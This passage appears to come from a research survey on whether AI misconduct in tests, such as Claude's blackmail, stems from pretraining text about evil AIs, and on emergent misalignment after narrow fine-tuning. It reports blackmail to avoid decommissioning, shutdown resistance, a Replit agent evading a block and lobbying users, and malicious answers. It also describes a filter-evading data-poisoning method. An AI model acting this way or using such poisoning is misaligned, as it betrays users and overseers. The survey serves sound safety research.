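Goldenberg and Gross, who study emotion in people, think that even the term "functional emotions" overstates what Anthropic found. In people, an emotion reorganises attention, memory, the speed of decisions and readiness to act for as long as the episode lasts. They see no such reorganisation in Claude, and conclude that Anthropic found concepts of emotions instead of states that function as emotions. They also note that the same emotion produces variable patterns in human brains, so a consistent vector for fear looks more like a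 learned meaning than an emotion.

The Mythos Preview results bear on one part of this objection. Steering the model with pleasant or unpleasant emotions changed how much it deliberated before acting, so the steering at least affected how the model reached a decision and not only what it wrote. But the researchers measured this over single continuations and under artificial steering, and Goldenberg and Gross ask for much more: sustained changes across several processes.

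## Do stories about AI cause the behaviour?

The emotion vectors suggest how a learned pattern might work inside a model, but they don't show which texts the model learned it from. A common suggestion is science fiction. For most of a century, writers have imagined machines that lie, kill and resist being switched off, and a model trained on their stories may act like those machines when someone puts it in the same position. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, because text about misbehaving AIs would help produce such AIs.

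Applied to the blackmail experiments, the argument has four premises:

1. The training text contains the pattern, in this case AIs that turn on people to protect themselves.
2. The model treats the new situation as an instance of that pattern.
3. Post-training did not produce the behaviour.
4. Changing the text changes the behaviour.

The argument depends on all four. The text could contain the pattern without affecting any agent, and better text could improve an agent whose misconduct had another cause.

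### Rogue AIs in the training text

Language models train on stories about rogue AIs, but it is hard to say how many. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) cites an analysis by Alex Reisner in *The Atlantic*, which found that about a third of the roughly 170,000 books used to train Meta's LLaMA were fiction. But most novels contain no AI, and books are only part of the training data.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) used a blocklist to remove text about AI from a web corpus, and it flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data. The list covered general discussion of AI as well as evil machines such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, so text about rogue AIs makes up an unknown fraction of that 9.3%.

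The same corpus also contains many stories about well-behaved AIs. *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, points out that there are thousands of stories about good AIs, thousands about bad ones, and millions about good and bad people. The presence of stories about bad AIs therefore doesn't by itself explain why a model would draw on them rather than on the others.

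### Does the model treat the situation as one of those stories?

Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) describes an attempt to find the documents behind a particular reply, in which a model said that it did not consent to being shut down. The researchers used influence functions, which estimate how much more likely the reply would become if training had included one more copy of a given document. Retraining the model for every document would cost far too much, so the method approximates the answer:

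influence(*z*) ≈ −∇*f*(θ)ᵀ **H**⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, *f* is the log-probability of the reply, *L*(*z*, θ) is the training loss on document *z*, and **H** is the curvature of the overall training loss. A document has a large positive influence if learning from it would move the parameters in a direction that makes the reply more likely.

For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential texts only shared phrases with the reply, such as "continue existing". For a model with 52 billion parameters, they were about survival instinct and humanlike emotions in AIs. In the talk *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions*, Roger Grosse mentions that one of the top documents was a passage about HAL from a sequel to *2001*. HAL does not resist shutdown in that passage, so the larger model cannot simply have copied resistance to shutdown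 from it.

This is the most direct evidence linking fiction about AI to a model's stated wish to survive, but it has serious limits. The model expressed a preference in conversation and did not act on it. The influence was also spread thinly over many documents, and the method may be unreliable for language models. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) tested it on several tasks and found that it performed poorly in most settings, partly because a change in a model's parameters need not produce a matching change in its behaviour. The HAL passage is worth following up, but it doesn't show how much of the behaviour comes from fiction.

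The main evidence for agents comes from an experiment by Kutasov and colleagues, in which Claude Sonnet 4 had a chance to sabotage cancer research. The model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a randomly chosen name instead of Claude. The researchers suggest that the model treats the scenario as a dramatic story, and that safety training has partly replaced its predictions of how an AI would act in one, but mainly when the AI is called Claude.

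The result shows that the model expects worse conduct from AIs in general than from Claude, but not where it learned that expectation. It could have learned it from news reports about real chatbots or from research papers on AI safety. The experiment also didn't vary how dramatic the scenario was. A more direct test would present the same facts once in the style of a thriller and once in flat office prose. If the model is continuing a story, the flat version should produce less misconduct.

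Kutasov and colleagues report another sign that the model does not fully identify with the Claude character. Experimental models they trained on documents about Claude's constitution still gave somewhat different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think", and so did Claude Opus 4.5. A model that doesn't fully identify with Claude could still play some other AI.

### Ruling out post-training

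Kutasov and colleagues think the blackmail more likely came from a gap in safety training than from an accidental reward or bad generalisation from other skills. Their evidence is that better examples in the safety data reduced misconduct, as did using extra documents to change the model's expectations before post-training, even though the later stages stayed the same. They also cite the fact that these gains lasted through reinforcement learning, during which even the baseline model improved.

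The first two reasons show only that developers can reduce the misconduct, which would be equally true if a badly designed reward had caused it. The third is more informative, but it covers only reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. The models had already seen ordinary examples of mathematics and coding, but they did not receive the long reinforcement learning on such tasks that commercial models do. The hypothesis about bad generalisation from other skills is therefore the least tested of the three.

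This is also the explanation that the AI Futures Project takes most seriously. In its view, training a model to succeed at hard problems teaches it to treat everything else as an obstacle. Its example is a coding agent on the platform Replit that edited a file it had been told not to change. When the company blocked its access, the agent wrote a separate script to get around the block, then tried to persuade users to make the edit. This explanation doesn't depend on the model having learned from science fiction. The group also notes that Claude behaves nothing like the Terminator in everyday use, and that it seems to share its developer's interest in animal welfare, which is absent from most internet text.

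A reader of the post replied that a model might play characters from pretraining only when a situation is far enough from anything in post-training, so everyday behaviour is the wrong place to look for them. Kutasov and colleagues later reached essentially the same diagnosis. The two positions may both be right about different kinds of misconduct. Claude Mythos Preview, for instance, cheated and overstepped its instructions more often than its base model, but was no more deceptive or destructive. Post-training could be the main source of overreach in coding, while blackmail comes from pretraining.

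### Pretraining models on different text about AI

The cleanest way to test the fourth premise is to train models from scratch on different text. Tice and colleagues did this with models of 6.9 billion parameters, at a cost of about 20,000 hours of computing on H100 chips for each run. Every model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of higher-quality data in a stage called midtraining. The models differed only in what they read about AI:

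- The unfiltered model received the ordinary corpus.
- The filtered model received the corpus without the text that the blocklist had flagged.
- Two further models received the ordinary corpus plus machine-written documents about AIs in high-stakes situations, amounting to about 1% of the tokens. In one set of documents the AIs chose the harmful action, and in the other they chose the good one.

The added documents took many forms, including research papers, news articles, textbook chapters, film summaries and passages of science fiction.

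The team then gave each model 4,174 questions, each a short scenario with two possible actions, and measured how often it picked the misaligned one. Claude Opus 4.5 had written the questions from well-known texts on AI safety. One question, inspired by *AI 2027*, puts the model in charge of designing its successor. The model can make the successor faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. For 2,671 of the questions, the training documents covered similar scenarios, with close to 2,800 documents of each kind per question. The other 1,503 questions had no matching documents, so they test whether the effect extends to scenarios the documents didn't cover.

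The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. The last two columns show the models after identical post-training, with a system prompt telling them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The models in the rows marked "midtraining only" and "very end only" were trained on about a tenth as many added documents.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Base model, matched questions | Base model, held-out questions | After post-training, matched | After post-training, held-out |
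|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45 | 40 | 34 | 31 |
| Filtered | 31 | 22 | 28 | 23 |
| Misaligned AIs added throughout | 51 | 40 | 21 | 15 |
| Misaligned AIs, midtraining only | 67 | 60 | 42 | 38 |
| Misaligned AIs, very end only | 74 | 68 | 43 | 38 |
| Aligned AIs added throughout | 9 | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| Aligned AIs, midtraining only | 6 | 4 | 14 | 13 |
| Aligned AIs, very end only | 1 | 1 | 9 | 9 |

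The results from the base models support the premise. Removing text about AI reduced misaligned choices from 45% to 31%, and adding documents about well-behaved AIs reduced them to 9%. The improvement carried over to the held-out questions. Adding documents about misaligned AIs throughout training had a much smaller effect, raising the rate to 51% on matched questions and leaving it at 40% on held-out ones. A model that guessed would score 50%, so neither 45% nor 51% indicates a strong preference for misaligned choices. Adding the documents at the very end of training produced a rate of 74%, which does indicate a strong preference and is the clearest demonstration that training on documents about misaligned AIs can make a base model choose as they do.

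After post-training, the model trained on text about misaligned AIs throughout pretraining ended up at 21%, well below the unfiltered model's 34%. If bad examples simply made models worse, its figure would have been higher. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with a clear idea of misconduct is easier to train out of it, which fits earlier findings about toxic text. They are less sure why the same model became more aligned early in midtraining, while it was still being trained on documents about misaligned AIs, and they found no obvious error in the set-up that would explain this. They trained each model only once, and their error bars reflect differences in question wording, so a fluke of one training run is also possible.

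This awkward result matters for the argument about science fiction because stories about rogue AIs are scattered through a real corpus, so the model that read such documents throughout training is closer to a commercial one. Adding the documents late did leave the finished model worse, at 42% or 43%, but that is more like targeted fine-tuning than the way a model ordinarily encounters fiction. The comparison between the filtered and unfiltered models best reflects ordinary text, and there post-training shrank the gap from 14 points to six, leaving a modest but worthwhile benefit from filtering.

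Other differences between models can matter more. Tice and colleagues also tested OLMo-2 and OLMo-3, open models of similar size trained without the added documents. With the same system prompt, these models made misaligned choices on 8% and 13% of the matched questions, about as rarely as the models trained on millions of documents about good AIs.

### Stories about well-behaved AIs

Kutasov and colleagues changed the training text for a much more capable model and tested it as an agent. They used synthetic document fine-tuning, which is further training on machine-written documents that resemble pretraining text. They trained a base model on 14 million tokens of plainly fictional stories about an AI that acts in line with Claude's constitution, then fine-tuned it on generic chat transcripts. The comparison model received only the chat fine-tuning.

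The stories significantly reduced misconduct in honeypot evaluations, although they were not about blackmail or the other temptations in the tests. Larger mixtures of stories and documents about the constitution later cut one model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. These results are better evidence for the fourth premise than any questionnaire, because the evaluations required the models to act.

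The evidence that stories cause the behaviour would be stronger with a second comparison model trained on 14 million tokens of other fiction, because training on stories can change a model in ways that have little to do with what the experimenters meant to teach. In *Story Imprinting*, GPT-4.1 chose a charity for future generations over one for people alive today 16% of the time. After training on stories that argued for both priorities without favouring either, it did so 69% of the time. Kutasov and colleagues say they are unsure which features of their stories matter.

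Tice and colleagues had less success with fiction. They tried 5,219 texts based on out-of-copyright novels, including a *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, and separately 28,872 new stories about a virtuous character whose name was a special token. Both sets worked much less well than documents that described AIs facing dilemmas like those in the test. The researchers point out that most of a novel is plot and scenery, and that a 6.9-billion-parameter model may be unable to apply lessons from gentle stories to high-stakes choices. The dilemma documents also resembled the test questions, which may be the main reason they worked so well. The two teams' results are compatible, since a larger model could generalise further from less, but it remains uncertain whether stories affect models' behaviour more than other kinds of text do.

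### When later training pulls the other way

Pretraining text may affect a model's behaviour only where later training doesn't address it. The AI Futures Project discusses an experiment in which Hu and colleagues (2025) trained one version of Claude on fake documents saying that it constantly reward hacks, and another on documents saying that it never does. The first version reward hacked more often, but every kind of post-training that addressed the model's conduct sharply reduced the behaviour.

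*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) found that the documents a model was trained on determined how it generalised from ambiguous examples. The researchers invented a world in which a model assigns ships to trade routes, so that no existing text could influence the answer. One set of documents described dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, and another described dispatchers who maximise profit. The researchers trained an open model, GLM-4.5-Air, on 190 million tokens of one set or the other, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which both motives lead to the same choice. When they then tested cases where the motives conflict, the model trained on the charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, and the model trained on the profit documents chose profit 92% of the time.

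Then they replaced 164 of those examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured profit. The charter-trained model now followed the charter only 13% of the time. With another model, they replaced the examples with reinforcement learning on the same ambiguous task. When that model could reason before answering, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then picked the profitable ship anyway.

These experiments fit the idea of a gap in safety training. If a few clear examples can override what a model learned from the documents, then the documents should matter most in situations that post-training examples didn't cover, such as agentic dilemmas in the case of Claude 4. But the same results make it risky to assume that a pattern from pretraining persists in a commercial model, because its post-training is far longer and is bound to include some examples of different behaviour.

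### Answers to questions and actions at work

Tice and colleagues acknowledge that the main weakness of their test is that their models are too small to work as agents, so it measures which of two described actions a model prefers. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* gives reasons to doubt that such preferences predict conduct. It compares a typical question with what an agent might receive. The question explains that the model will be retired tomorrow and asks whether it would secretly copy itself. The agent receives a mix of lunch plans, a fire safety policy and a cheerful email announcing an upgrade, and has to work out that the upgrade means its own replacement. It isn't given two options to choose from, and copying itself would take several steps.

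The study by Baines and colleagues shows that the worry is justified. After the 2% of conflicting examples, the charter-trained model had largely stopped following the charter, but it still described and endorsed it in conversation about as readily as before. A questionnaire about its values would have missed the change. The results of Tice and colleagues are therefore good evidence that text about AIs shapes a model's statements about what an AI should or would do. The argument that such text also shapes what an agent does depends on the story experiment by Kutasov and colleagues.

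### Science fiction, other writing about AI, and stories about people

No experiment has removed only science fiction from the training data. The blocklist removed technical writing and ordinary news along with stories about evil computers. Unexpectedly, the filtered base model scored higher than the unfiltered one on a test of Machiavellian, narcissistic and psychopathic traits. Tice and colleagues think this is because it had learned little about how an AI should behave, so its answers were closer to random guesses. The 14-point improvement on the main test may therefore come from removing the stories, from removing essays that explain why an AI might want to deceive its makers, or from something else.

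Adding stories about admirable AIs to the training data cannot settle whether stories about AI cause misconduct, because the added stories might restrain a model whose misconduct had nothing to do with fiction.

There is some reason to suspect that essays about AI risk contribute to the behaviour. In a typical blackmail transcript that Kutasov and colleagues reproduce, the model reasons that decommissioning would permanently end its ability to serve American interests, and that it must therefore act. Fictional machines sometimes talk like this, but writers on AI risk also commonly argue that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to avoid shutdown. The system prompt had also nudged the agent towards this reasoning.

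Stories about people are an even more obvious source. Threatening to tell an executive's wife about an affair is a plot from human melodrama, which is far more common in pretraining text than science fiction, where AIs such as HAL and Skynet kill their opponents. *Story Imprinting* shows that the Assistant can learn from human characters even when no AI appears in the story. Besides the stories about helpers who turned to sabotage when insulted, it used stories in which a human character helps with spreadsheets and shows whether they enjoy it only through body language, never by stating a preference. It trained Kimi-K2.6 on these stories, then asked the model to choose between a spreadsheet task and comforting someone, a choice no character had made. The model chose the spreadsheet 66% of the time if the characters had seemed to like spreadsheets, 16% if they had seemed to dislike them, and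 43% after neutral stories.

A model could learn from stories about people that someone who is cornered and knows a secret will use it, and apply this to itself without any story about a machine. The name experiment doesn't count against this, because a randomly named AI could as easily behave like a person in a thriller as like HAL. A model may also combine the two sources, learning blackmail from stories about people and learning from stories about AI that an AI would mind being replaced.

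Researchers could separate the effects of fiction about AIs from those of stories about human blackmail by training three models: one without the AI fiction, one without the blackmail stories, and one without an equal amount of unrelated fiction. They would then run all three as agents. The models would have to be large enough to do office work, which would make the experiment far more expensive than the runs by Tice and colleagues.

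### What Anthropic said in public

Anthropic's own accounts differ in how much they claim. In their technical post, Kutasov and colleagues write that the model "most likely" learned its expectations of AIs from science fiction. Their shorter version for general readers traces the blackmail to the pretrained model without singling out any kind of text. It also gives two hypotheses instead of three and does not list training on other skills as a separate possible cause.

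In a post on X, quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company went further and named the original source of the behaviour as "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". It added that post-training at the time had made the behaviour neither worse nor better. The experiments do not establish the first claim, because none of them removed such text. They only partly support the second, because runs aimed at harmlessness cannot show that post-training as a whole didn't make the behaviour worse. Post-training also seems to have improved the behaviour somewhat, since Claude Sonnet 4 behaved better under its own name, and a scaled-down version of the safety training slightly reduced misconduct in a smaller model.

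Journalists narrowed the claim again. "Internet text" would include research papers and forum arguments, but *Anthropic says 'evil AI' stories were responsible for Claude's blackmail attempts* (Leistner, 2026) summarised the cause as fictional stories. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) made the same claim in its headline, although the article calls the explanation plausible but probably incomplete. It also describes the remedy as stories in which fictional AIs face the same kinds of dilemma and choose better. But the stories in the 14-million-token experiment did not target those dilemmas. That makes the result interesting, because a model trained on stories that did might only have learned the right answer to the test.

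## How narrow fine-tuning changes behaviour elsewhere

The researchers in the previous section changed what a model read about AI to make it behave differently. A company that adapts a model usually wants to change only how it does one task, such as answering insurance queries. It fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a few hundred or a few thousand examples of that task, and expects everything else to stay the same.

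Nothing in fine-tuning guarantees that its effects stay within the task being trained. The model uses the same internal numbers for every task, and training adjusts whichever of them make the example answers more likely. If the examples are about insurance, the model might learn a rule about insurance, but a change in the Assistant's general character can also make those answers more likely. If a corner-cutting clerk would have been more likely to write the examples, the model can fit them by becoming more like that clerk in other tasks too.

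Something similar seems to have happened in a commercial model. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic found, after releasing Claude Opus 4.7, that a dataset meant to teach business skills had made the model more dishonest.

### Insecure code

The best-known demonstration is *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Betley and colleagues. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, the model behind most versions of ChatGPT at the time, on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw. A typical request was to write a function that copies a file, and nothing in the data labelled the code as insecure (Quanta Magazine, *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil*).

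The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. It wrote that AI should enslave humans, and it advised a user who was tired of her husband to bake him muffins laced with antifreeze. Betley and colleagues call it emergent misalignment when training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave broadly.

The commonly cited figure, that 20% of the fine-tuned GPT-4o's answers were misaligned, comes from eight questions the researchers selected. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%, which is a better guide to the model's general behaviour. The original GPT-4o almost never gave such answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo showed the effect at lower rates, and GPT-4o mini showed it only when the researchers asked for code.

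*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two control datasets from the original study. In one, the assistant answered the same requests with secure code. In the other, the code was still insecure, but the user asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class on security. Neither dataset made GPT-4o broadly misaligned. Because the second dataset taught the model to write the same insecure code, the code alone can't explain the misalignment in the original study.

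A loss of safety training doesn't explain the misalignment either. The misaligned model still refused to give a recipe for napalm. Betley and colleagues also compared it with models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests, which gave malicious answers to innocent questions much less often.

Later studies produced the effect without code, and even with harmless training data. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on answers that expressed unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. This also made the model somewhat misaligned, whereas training on popular tastes did not.

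### Archaic bird names

In later work on what they call weird generalisation, Betley and another group of colleagues fine-tuned a model to use outdated names for bird species, and it then behaved as if it were living in the nineteenth century. According to the abstract, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations*, the model cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. Marks and colleagues add that the model gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct between 1876 and 1889.

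The example is useful because it involves no malice. Old bird names, the telegraph and the 38 states have little in common except the kind of person who would mention them. A commenter on Schneier's post plausibly suggested that the model behaved this way because its pretraining text contains many nineteenth-century writers but probably nobody who is modern on every subject except birds. The broad change was therefore closer to what the model had already learned than the narrow one was.

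The same work shows how someone could exploit this. The researchers wrote 90 question-and-answer pairs with details that match Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner. No single pair is harmful or identifies Hitler, so a filter for harmful examples would not have removed any of them. But a model trained on the pairs adopted a Hitler persona and became broadly misaligned.

### The toxic persona feature

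In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They first showed that fine-tuning the model on incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects also made it broadly misaligned, and that subtle errors had a slightly stronger effect than absurd ones. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's activity as it read pretraining text.

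The researchers started with 2.1 million features and picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning on bad answers. They steered the model with each one and kept the ten that affected misalignment most. The feature with the largest effect, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, responds in pretraining text to quotations from morally questionable characters. It also responds to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round safety training) that involve the model adopting a persona. Adding the feature to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed them.

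Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm, including long satirical passages of terrible advice. That makes sense, because a humorist might also write that people should never see a doctor. The phrase "bad boy persona" even appeared in the written reasoning of some models that Wang and colleagues had rewarded for bad answers.

These results link emergent misalignment to human writing more directly than the behaviour alone does, because GPT-4o had the feature before anyone fine-tuned it on bad answers. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) gives stronger evidence that broad misalignment depends on such features. The study removed a small set of persona directions from a model's activations throughout fine-tuning, and broad misalignment fell from 27.7% to zero.

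In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tried to trace similar features in four open models back to particular kinds of text. Because the models' training data is undisclosed, they instead searched a million web documents for those that activated the features most. They found descriptions of villains from fan sites, accounts of domination and abuse, and a lot of sarcastic opinion writing.

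Fine-tuning on these documents mostly made the models incoherent rather than reliably misaligned, even after the researchers had turned the documents into answers to prompts. But when another model wrote new questions and answers based on the documents, fine-tuning on those made 10.4% of Gemma 3 27B's answers misaligned, compared with 4.0% when the questions and answers were based on random web pages. The content mattered, but so did the form or phrasing of the answers, and the experiment can't separate the effect of form from that of phrasing. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches a villainous character the model has already learned to the Assistant's role, rather than teaching it a new one. They did not test whether a model pretrained without such documents would be less susceptible to the change.

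Wang and colleagues also found that about 120 examples of secure code brought the misaligned GPT-4o back to almost normal behaviour. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives a reason for caution about such results. A few good examples also seemed to restore a misaligned model to normal behaviour at once, but the effect depended largely on differences in answer length. When the lengths were matched, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

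### Training answers as evidence about a character

According to the persona selection model, each training answer is evidence about who the Assistant is. Marks and colleagues use this model to explain the results of fine-tuning on both insecure code and bird names.

Here is an illustrative example with invented numbers. A model gives a malicious persona a weight of 5% and a well-meaning one 95%. It then trains on an ordinary programming request that the Assistant has answered with insecure code, without any explanation. Suppose the malicious persona is ten times as likely to give such an answer. Bayes' rule multiplies its weight by ten relative to the other's:

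| Unexplained insecure answers | Malicious : well-meaning | Weight of the malicious persona |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 : 95 | 5% |
| 1 | 50 : 95 | 50/145 ≈ 34% |
| 2 | 500 : 95 | 500/595 ≈ 84% |

If the prompt had asked for insecure code, both personas would have done as the user asked, so they would predict the answer equally well. The ratio between them would stay at 5 : 95, however many such answers the model trained on. This is how the persona account explains why the classroom version of the data did no apparent harm.

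### Inoculation prompting

Developers can use the same idea deliberately. In inoculation prompting, they add an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leave it out when they use the model. Tan and colleagues demonstrated this by training GPT-4.1 on maths problems with answers written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. Ordinary training taught the model both habits. When every training prompt began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals.

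They then added the line "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three datasets that cause emergent misalignment: the insecure code, examples of reward hacking and the unpopular tastes. When tested without the line, each fine-tuned model was much less misaligned, although it had still learned the narrow habit. The line had to describe the unwanted behaviour, since a similar prompt about users often asking for code had no such effect.

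Tan and colleagues explain the result in terms of surprise. The instruction makes the bad answer more likely before any training, so training has less to change. Under the usual penalty of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability of the target token, training pushes that token's score up in proportion to 1 − *p*. An instruction that raises *p* from 0.05 to 0.90 therefore reduces 1 − *p* from 0.95 to 0.10. This explanation fits the persona account but doesn't depend on it, because a smaller push would also protect a model that had no personas.

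Inoculation can also hide misalignment instead of preventing it. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the classroom experiment with GPT-4.1 and again found almost no misalignment on ordinary questions. But when they wrapped the same questions in a request for help with class materials, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. For GPT-4o, the rate was only 0.3%. Models inoculated with the "malicious, evil assistant" line misbehaved under harmless system prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", while the original model did not.

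Diluting bad data with good data, which is closer to what a company would do by accident, had a similar result. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% helpful chat. It gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of ordinary questions, but to 22.3% when the system prompt asked it to write its answer as a Python string. The request for Python brought back behaviour the standard test had missed. When the mixture was instead poisonous recipes for fish dishes and safe recipes for other dishes, the model gave misaligned answers to 8.7% of messages from a user bored on a fishing trip, and to none from a user bored on a road trip.

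The illustrative example cannot produce this pattern, because each of its personas is either malicious or well-meaning in every setting. It would need a third persona that is malicious only in certain contexts, or weights that depend on the prompt.

### Predicting how far a change will spread

Inoculation works only if developers know which side effect to expect, and they may not be able to predict it by reading the data. Ye and colleagues built an automated search that produced 6,575 small datasets, most with about 150 examples. Models trained on these datasets show side effects such as resisting shutdown or threatening the user. One dataset consists of answers to everyday questions, yet a model trained on it apologises repeatedly when criticised.

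The team showed 64 of the datasets to machine-learning researchers and asked them to choose each dataset's side effect from a list of eight. In 63% of trials, the researchers chose a behaviour that the dataset did cause, compared with 50% expected from guessing. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 86%, partly because it often chose "resisting shutdown", which two-thirds of these datasets caused. When only the behaviour that the search had aimed for counted as correct, the researchers scored 21% and the model 57%, compared with 12.5% expected from guessing.

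The search was for data with hidden side effects, so these numbers don't show how often a company's own data would have them. Many of the effects were also small, and some disappeared when Ye and colleagues trained the model again.

In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) asked whether a developer who has measured how strongly a model shows a persona in the domain it was trained on can predict how often that persona will appear in other domains. They define a persona as a consistent pattern of behaviour that a short description can capture, such as "unsafe" or "sycophantic". Its rate in a domain is the share of sampled answers that show it. A persona generalises if fine-tuning in one domain makes it appear in a domain absent from the training data.

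The team fine-tuned five open models from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Falcon Mamba families, with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For the unsafe persona, they trained on dangerous advice about either medicine or extreme sports, then tested the models on the other subject and on cooking, cybersecurity, DIY and social questions. For sycophancy, they trained on legal or medical advice and also tested on finance, security and sports. They varied the amount of data, learning rate, training length and several other settings. Another model judged the answers.

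The rates in the two domains fell close to a straight line once the researchers had transformed them:

**Φ⁻¹(*p*out) ≈ α + β · Φ⁻¹(*p*in)**

Here *p*in is the rate in the training domain, *p*out is the rate in the other domain, and α and β are constants for that pair of domains. The probit function, Φ⁻¹, converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 16% becomes about −1, 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. With invented values of α = −0.5 and β = 0.6, a model that gives unsafe answers to half of the medical questions would give them to about 31% of the DIY questions. If the medical rate rose to 84%, the DIY rate would rise to about 54%.

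For each of the 14 pairs of domains in the main analysis, one line explained at least 90% of the variation across all five models (R² ≥ 0.9). In a harder test, which fitted the line on four models and predicted the fifth, the median R² was 0.94 for sycophancy but only 0.67 for unsafe advice. OLMo-3 was one of the exceptions. When it learned unsafe advice about extreme sports, its slope for medical questions was 0.16, while the other models had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66. A developer relying on the shared line would have misjudged how OLMo-3's behaviour would spread.

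Common ways of restraining fine-tuning did not help much. Changing the learning rate or the length of training reduced the spread of a trait mostly by reducing how strongly the model learned it. Training only the last three layers, rather than only the first three, did reduce how much unsafe advice spread relative to how strongly the model learned it, in all ten pairs of domains. This made almost no difference to sycophancy, which spread to new subjects about as strongly as it appeared in the original one.

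The method is useful for a developer who already knows which trait to look for and has calibrated the line for the right pair of domains. It also needs a measurement from the fine-tuned model, so it can't screen a dataset before training. The domains were all kinds of advice, and the same trait was measured in both domains of each pair. A developer could not have used such a line to predict that training on bird names would change a model's answer about the number of US states. Nobody has shown that such a line exists between advice in a chat and actions by an agent.

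### Is fine-tuning really Bayesian updating?

Bayesian updating is probably better as an analogy for fine-tuning than as a description of it. It often predicts the direction of a change correctly, and it does best with the contrast between unexplained and requested insecure code. It is much worse at predicting the size of a change. By the example's arithmetic, a third insecure answer would raise the malicious persona's weight to 98%, and 6,000 would raise it to almost 100%. Yet GPT-4o gave malicious answers to only about 6% of the broader set of questions. The rate may be lower because 6,000 similar examples are not 6,000 independent pieces of evidence, or because a malicious character often behaves politely. Both explanations are reasonable, but together they could fit almost any rate.

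The results on layers are a more serious difficulty for the comparison with Bayesian updating, in which the outcome depends only on the starting weights and the evidence. Mukherjee and colleagues kept the training examples the same and changed only which layers could learn from them. Once the models had learned the unsafe trait well, it spread less to other domains if only the later layers had changed, even when the models showed it equally often in the training domain. The outcome therefore also depends on the training procedure.

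In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue against the persona explanation altogether. They used the original model's activations to measure how close 822 test prompts were to the fine-tuning data. Closer prompts tended to get more malicious answers from the fine-tuned model, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice. They also rewrote advice as code and code as advice while keeping the content, which cut misalignment by about half on average. If training had simply switched the Assistant to an evil character, distance and format should have mattered less.

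For comparison, they told the original models to act evil and found an average correlation of only −0.08. But the correlation was −0.66 for one model and +0.69 for another, so the average is weak evidence that a prompted persona's behaviour is unrelated to distance. The main result is still evidence against a complete switch of character. It is compatible with a persona whose influence depends on the context, which Dubiński and colleagues also needed to explain their results with fishing trips and Python strings. But a persona explanation then needs a way to predict which contexts will bring the character out, and Li and colleagues' measure of distance predicts this better than any description of the character does.

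A single malicious persona is also too simple an explanation. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) likewise reports that models with similar overall rates of misalignment can differ greatly in which behaviours have changed. A mixture of personas could explain these differences if fine-tuning changes only how much each one contributes. But *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) suggests that it also changes the personas themselves. After harmful fine-tuning, models asked to play a range of characters answered questionnaires in a cruder, more all-or-nothing way, as if the characters had lost detail.

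## Incidents in real use, and how far they can be attributed to learned scripts

Researchers who fine-tune a model know what they trained it on and can repeat the experiment with one thing changed. When an agent misbehaves in real use, outsiders usually have only its public messages and whatever its owner chooses to disclose. They may notice that it behaved like a person, but they have little evidence to test whether it learned that behaviour from human writing. People also tend to share the incidents that make good stories, so the best-known cases would look like human dramas even if most agent failures did not.

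For each incident, it helps to ask what the agent did, what its instructions were, which human pattern its behaviour resembled, and what else could explain it.

### An agent attacks a software maintainer

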